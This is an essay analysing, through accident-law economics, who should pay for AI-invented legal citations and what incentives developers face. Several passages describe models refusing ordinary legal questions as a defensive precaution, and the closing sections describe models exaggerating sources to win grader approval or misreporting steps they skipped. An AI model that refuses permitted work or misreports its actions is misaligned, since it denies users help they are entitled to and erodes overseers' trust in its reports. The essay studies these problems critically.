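Economists who study accident law look for rules that minimise the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argued on efficiency grounds that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them". Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider, and Calabresi and Hirschoff drew on the idea to propose a test for strict liability.

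The cheapest cost avoider, the party who can prevent invented citations at the lowest cost, depends on how many documents we consider. For a single brief it is the lawyer, who can look up ten cases for far less than it costs to retrain a model. But when a developer lowers its model's error rate, every document the model writes benefits. If a million users each pay $30 for an automated check of one document, they spend $30 million, and they have to spend it again on the next million documents.

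Calabresi and Melamed also considered what to do when nobody knows who can avoid the harm most cheaply. They would put the cost on the party that can most easily correct a mistake in assigning it by bargaining with the others. That favours charging the developer, which already has a contract with every user and could offer a discount to those who run a citation checker. A million users cannot easily get together to pay for better training.

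### When both sides can prevent the harm

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) analyses accidents that two parties can each make less likely. In one example, an accident costs 100, and its probability falls from 15% to 6% if both the injurer and the victim take care. The table uses these numbers, with the developer as the injurer and the user as the victim.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
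|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| User only | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Developer only | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The total is lowest when both take care. If users bear every loss, they take care but the developer does not, and the total is 14. If the developer always pays, users have no reason to check, and the total is 13. Shavell shows that several rules would lead both to take care. For example, a court could make the developer pay only if it was careless, or make it pay unless the user was careless.

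Excusing the developer whenever the user was careless would give developers little reason to prevent invented cases. A lawyer who looks up every case will find nearly all the invented ones before filing. When one reaches a judge, the user has almost always been careless, so the developer would almost never pay. Shavell's example is different because careful victims still have some accidents. The rule would have more effect on misrepresented authority, which a careful reader can miss.

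A court that wanted to influence both parties over invented cases would have to divide the loss between them when both had been careless. Shavell finds that the division makes no difference if the rules lead everyone to take care. The division matters when some people are careless anyway, and the steady supply of sanctions cases shows that some are.

Current law does not divide the loss in this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies Shavell's analysis to AI, points out that the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. It also says that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who should bear this liability.

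### How much of the saving reaches the developer?

Suppose people use a model to write a million documents, 2% of them contain a fabrication, and each of those 20,000 documents causes an expected loss of $2,000. The total loss is $40 million. If the developer halves the fabrication rate, users save $20 million, or $20 per document. The developer gains only what buyers will pay for the improvement, which depends on how much of the risk they perceive.

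| Share of the risk buyers perceive | Extra they would pay per document | Developer's gain | Saving left with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20 | $20 million | $0 |
| Half | $10 | $10 million | $10 million |
| None | $0 | $0 | $20 million |

If the improvement costs $12 million, it is worth making, because it saves $20 million. But the developer would lose money on it unless buyers perceived at least 60% of the risk.

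The table assumes that the developer can charge the most buyers are willing to pay. In a competitive market, rivals would eventually match the improvement and drive the price down, so users would keep most of the saving. The developer's main reason to improve would then be the fear of losing customers. In Shavell's analysis, that fear is enough if customers can tell which seller is safer.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains why this condition matters. Suppose that diners know the average risk of food poisoning but not the risk at any particular restaurant. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more, because diners do not know that it is safer, so no restaurant has a reason to improve. Many lawyers have probably learned from publicity about sanctions that AI invents cases, but not which model invents the fewest. Published tests give no simple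 answer, because error rates vary so much between tasks. Buyers who know only the average risk, even accurately, belong in the bottom row of the table.

The example also assumes that users bear the whole loss, and sanctions have a clearer effect on this assumption. Suppose the user bears only $800 of each $2,000 loss, and the opponent and the court bear the rest. Even fully informed buyers would then pay only $8 million for the improvement, and the developer would not make it. If judges made users repay the other $1,200 in half the cases, the user's expected loss would rise to $1,400 and the improvement would be worth $14 million to buyers. A sanction can therefore give a developer a reason to improve its model even if the developer pays none of it, but only if buyers can see the improvement.

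Making developers liable would make their incentive depend less on buyers. In the earlier case, users bore the whole loss but perceived only half of the risk. If courts instead made the developer pay a quarter of each loss, the improvement would save the developer $5 million in compensation. Buyers would pay $7.5 million more for the improved model, half of the $15 million they would still save. The total of $12.5 million would just cover the cost of the improvement.

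### Lost sales and buyers' requirements

Business customers are the most likely to notice a difference between models. Shavell expects commercial buyers to know risks better than consumers because they buy repeatedly and in large quantities. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June. Developers therefore have customers who could punish them for fabrications.

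These customers say they care about the problem. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's own survey of 820 respondents, in which 55% of organisations named reliability and hallucinations as their top challenge in adopting generative AI. But organisations that report this concern may not cancel contracts over it, and no developer seems to have announced a change in its training after losing customers over fabrications.

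A buyer can turn this concern into a purchasing rule by putting a price on errors. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rates a model by the total cost of each query, including the cost of errors and abstentions. Suppose one model makes errors on 2% of requests and declines 1%, while a more cautious one makes errors on 1% and declines 10%. If each refusal costs the buyer $50 and each error costs $200, failures cost an average of $4.50 per request with the first model and $7 with the cautious one. If each error costs $2,000, the cautious model's failures cost less, at $25 per request compared with $40.50.

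The cautious model becomes the better choice once an error costs more than $450. Sanctions make errors more expensive, so they could persuade a law firm to switch to a model that admits uncertainty more often. But the firm would need reliable error rates for its own kind of work, and it would have to count the harm from refusals separately from the harm from fabrications.

Buyers could also write a maximum fabrication rate into their contracts, although no public contract with a developer seems to contain one. Anthropic's published terms make customers responsible for evaluating the model's output and warning their own users to check facts independently. Australia's new contract clauses make consulting firms fully responsible for their work, which may lead those firms to demand more accurate tools. Nobody has reported that a developer changed a model in response.

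### Reputation

Court orders damage the lawyer's reputation more than the developer's. Most of the decisions that Pfefferkorn studied did not name the AI tool. Users may not blame the developer either. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, many participants held companies responsible, but others blamed the model or the user, and disclaimers made it less clear who was responsible.

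Developers treat their reputation as a financial risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, and that this could make safety incidents, regulatory intervention or "reputational harm" more likely. The warning is about AI safety in general, and fabrications such as invented page numbers are a small part of that.

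The best evidence that a developer has changed what it tests and trains for is OpenAI's proposal to stop rewarding guesses, and its small version of GPT-5 that admits uncertainty more often. Embarrassment over fake court cases may have contributed to these changes, but OpenAI's published explanation is about statistics and benchmarks.

Concern for reputation can also push developers to train models that guess, because most public tests reward guessing. Even WildBench, which gives partial credit for uncertainty, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor hallucinations, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A poor test score is public when the model is released, whereas a sanction against a lawyer reaches the developer months later, if at all.

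### Lawsuits, insurance and regulation

Lawsuits and legal threats have produced the clearest signs of changed products. ChatGPT stopped writing the name of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue. Google's summary about the Munich publisher had changed by the time the court ruled. Each change addressed a single complaint, and neither shows that the developer trained the model to be more careful about other people.

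OpenAI changed its terms, not the model, when it banned using ChatGPT for legal advice without a professional involved. It did this before Nippon sued, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the ban.

A company may respond to legal claims it expects as well as those it has already faced. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic told investors that its agents could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that it was unsure how far its contracts would protect it. This risk gives the company a financial reason to make its agents reliable. It is not publicly known whether the risk has influenced Anthropic's training.

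Insurers could give developers a steadier incentive than occasional lawsuits do. An insurer that covers thousands of law firms could compare their claims and charge less to those using a more accurate model. Firms would then have a reason to choose that model even if they could not measure its accuracy. But insurers have been excluding AI errors from policies, and those exclusions apply whichever model the customer chooses. No insurer's terms are known to have led a developer to change a model.

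Regulation has also applied mostly to users, through court filing rules and professional discipline. The GDPR does impose a duty of accuracy on AI companies, but no regulator seems to have required a developer to meet a target for fabrications or calibration.

### Would liability buy the wrong thing?

A developer that faces damages will look for the cheapest way to reduce claims, which may not be to improve the model's calibration. A disclaimer costs almost nothing, and OpenAI's warnings helped it win the *Walters* case. Filtering out a person's name takes much less work than finding out why a model makes false accusations about them. Refusing all legal or medical questions prevents many wrong answers, but also many useful ones.

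Shavell explains that firms may take excessive precautions when they cannot predict what a court will consider careful enough. His examples include doctors who practise "defensive medicine". The equivalent for a chatbot would be refusing to explain a filing deadline because some answers about deadlines are wrong.

Restrictive and defensive reactions to AI failures are common. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses reported in 6,893 entries from three databases of AI incidents. They had to add four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks:

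- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

The added categories accounted for between 37% and 42% of the labels, depending on the database. The study covers responses by many kinds of organisation to many kinds of AI incident, and it does not establish whether anyone carried out the reported actions or whether they worked, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a lawsuit leads to a filter. Popchanovska and colleagues usefully separate denial from attempts to reduce risk, because denial can delay the information that others need to prevent further harm.

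Some critics of OpenAI would regard more refusals as a success. Eran Kahana argued for built-in refusals in his article for Stanford Law School. He would judge a developer by whether it had installed controls against a foreseeable type of harm, not by each false answer. He argues that liability for every answer would be unlimited and practically impossible to insure.

His test is better than the control he proposes. A court could apply the same test but ask whether the developer had made its model look up citations or flag any it could not confirm. Those controls address false citations while still letting the model explain the law.

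Strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful, would give free services an especially strong reason to refuse requests. If a draft has a 1% chance of causing a $2,000 loss, the developer's expected liability is $20. A law firm might pay $20 more for a useful draft. But a developer that earns a few cents from a person without a lawyer would probably have its model refuse to write the draft, even if it was worth hundreds of dollars to that person.

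### Tying liability to signals of doubt

One answer to these objections is to base liability on how often a model is wrong and whether it warns the user when it is likely to be wrong. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes a suitable measure, the rate of "wrong-but-confident" answers. If the test counted only doubts that the model expressed about particular statements, a developer could not improve this rate by adding a general notice under the text box.

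However, it could improve the rate by making the model hedge everything. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* notes that small changes in incentives can shift errors from confident to hedged without changing the task's difficulty. Suppose that a model writes 100 citations, two of them fake. If it marks all 100 as doubtful, it has warned the user about both fakes, but the user still has to check every citation. If it marks five, including both fakes, the user has only five to check. A court or regulator would therefore need to consider both how many fakes the model marked and how many of its warnings were justified.

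Another difficulty, Shavell argues, is that when courts penalise only carelessness, a firm that investigates a risk may create evidence that it could have done more. A claimant's lawyer could use a developer's internal tests for fabrication against it, so the developer may prefer not to run them. Independent testing would help, because the developer could not avoid bad results by choosing not to test. Strict liability would also help, because the claimant would not need to prove what the developer knew.

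Liability tied to useful warnings is therefore possible, but it would first require agreement on the tests, and no court has yet adopted such a rule. Restrepo and colleagues write that there is no settled product liability doctrine for failures of AI legal research. They see a possible opening in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, where a New York trial court let claims over an algorithm's design proceed. Until courts develop such a doctrine, the objection is strong, because defences that take little effort already work in some courts.

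### Do users know the stakes?

Many people think that the user alone should pay for AI fabrications, because only the user knows what a document is for. An invented case is harmless in a short story but can lose someone an appeal. Calabresi and Melamed give this view some support. When it is uncertain whether a benefit is worth its cost, they would put the cost on whoever can best compare the two.

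The argument applies well to a law firm that buys a research tool. Shavell gives the similar example of a business that buys a commercial freezer. The business knows roughly how often freezers fail and decides how much food to store in its own. It is also responsible for maintaining the freezer, and a court would struggle to judge whether the maintenance was adequate. He concludes that the manufacturer should pay only if it was careless. A law firm likewise knows how much depends on a brief and decides how thoroughly to check it.

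Shavell favours strict liability for a microwave oven with a possible radiation risk, because buyers do not understand the risk and can do little about it, and courts would struggle to judge the design. A consumer chatbot is similar in that its users often do not know how often its answers are made up, and a judge would find its training hard to assess. But unlike the microwave's buyers, chatbot users can reduce the risk by checking the answers.

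People can also know the stakes without knowing the risk. A woman appealing against the loss of her benefits knows what she could lose, but she may have no idea that a chatbot can invent a case. Even experienced users can misjudge the risk. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a run of correct answers makes a later fabrication more dangerous because it builds trust. Their argument comes from a highly simplified mathematical model, not from observing lawyers, but a lawyer who finds that the first five citations are correct might well skip checking the sixth.

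Users can agree to the disclaimers in software contracts without knowing the risk they are accepting. Shavell imagines buyers who do not realise that an electric pencil sharpener can throw off splinters. They see no value in a warranty against splinters, so manufacturers sell the sharpener without one and have too little reason to make it safer. Users who do not expect fabrications will likewise see no value in a warranty of accuracy, and will accept a clause disclaiming it.

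The argument is weakest when the harm falls on people who never chose the tool. An opponent who has to expose an invented case did not agree to the developer's terms or influence the tool's price. If the user is a self-represented litigant with no money, making only the user liable leaves the opponent uncompensated and gives the developer no incentive to change the model.

It therefore makes sense to leave sanctions with the user, because a judge needs someone who will answer for the document. That reason does not apply to compensation. Law firms can negotiate with their suppliers over who pays it. But where the user could not reasonably have known the risk, or the loss falls on a third party, there is a good case for making the developer pay part of it.

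### Would fewer fake citations mean a more honest model?

An honest model, in the sense used in AI training, asserts only what it has grounds for and admits what it does not know. A developer can eliminate invented sources without changing either behavior, so fewer fake citations would not necessarily mean a more honest model.

Suppose a draft contains 20 citations, of which two are invented and four refer to real cases that do not support the text. A checker finds the two invented cases, and the software replaces them with real cases on the same subject that also do not support the text. The draft now has no invented cases, but six of the 20 statements still lack support. A judge who searched for the cases would find all 20, although the draft would be as misleading as before and harder to correct.

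Training a model to abstain is more promising, because it rewards the model for detecting when it lacks the information to answer. But a model that learns to abstain on citations may not do so on other statements, just as Naboulsi's classifier for general true and false statements did not work on citations.

Citations are unusually easy to verify because the reader knows where to look. It is much harder to verify a summary of a long document, a model's stated reasons for a conclusion, or its report of what it has done. If a model reports that it opened and read all ten cases, the user can confirm that the cases exist but needs a log of the model's actions to confirm that it opened them. Even a complete log would not show whether the model's stated reasons for a conclusion were the real ones.

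Graders have the same difficulty during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers even when they contain errors, and sometimes mark fluent falsehoods as correct. If a developer adds a reliable citation check to such a judge, the model will learn to cite real sources, but the judge may still reward it for exaggerating what those sources say.

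Shavell describes the same effect in drivers. A court can find out how fast a driver was going but not how often the driver usually looked in the mirror. If drivers pay only when a court finds them careless, they have a reason to drive at a safe speed but less reason to use the mirror. Penalties for invented cases likewise give developers a reason to make models cite real cases, which a judge can check in a database, but much less reason to make models report truthfully that they skipped a step.
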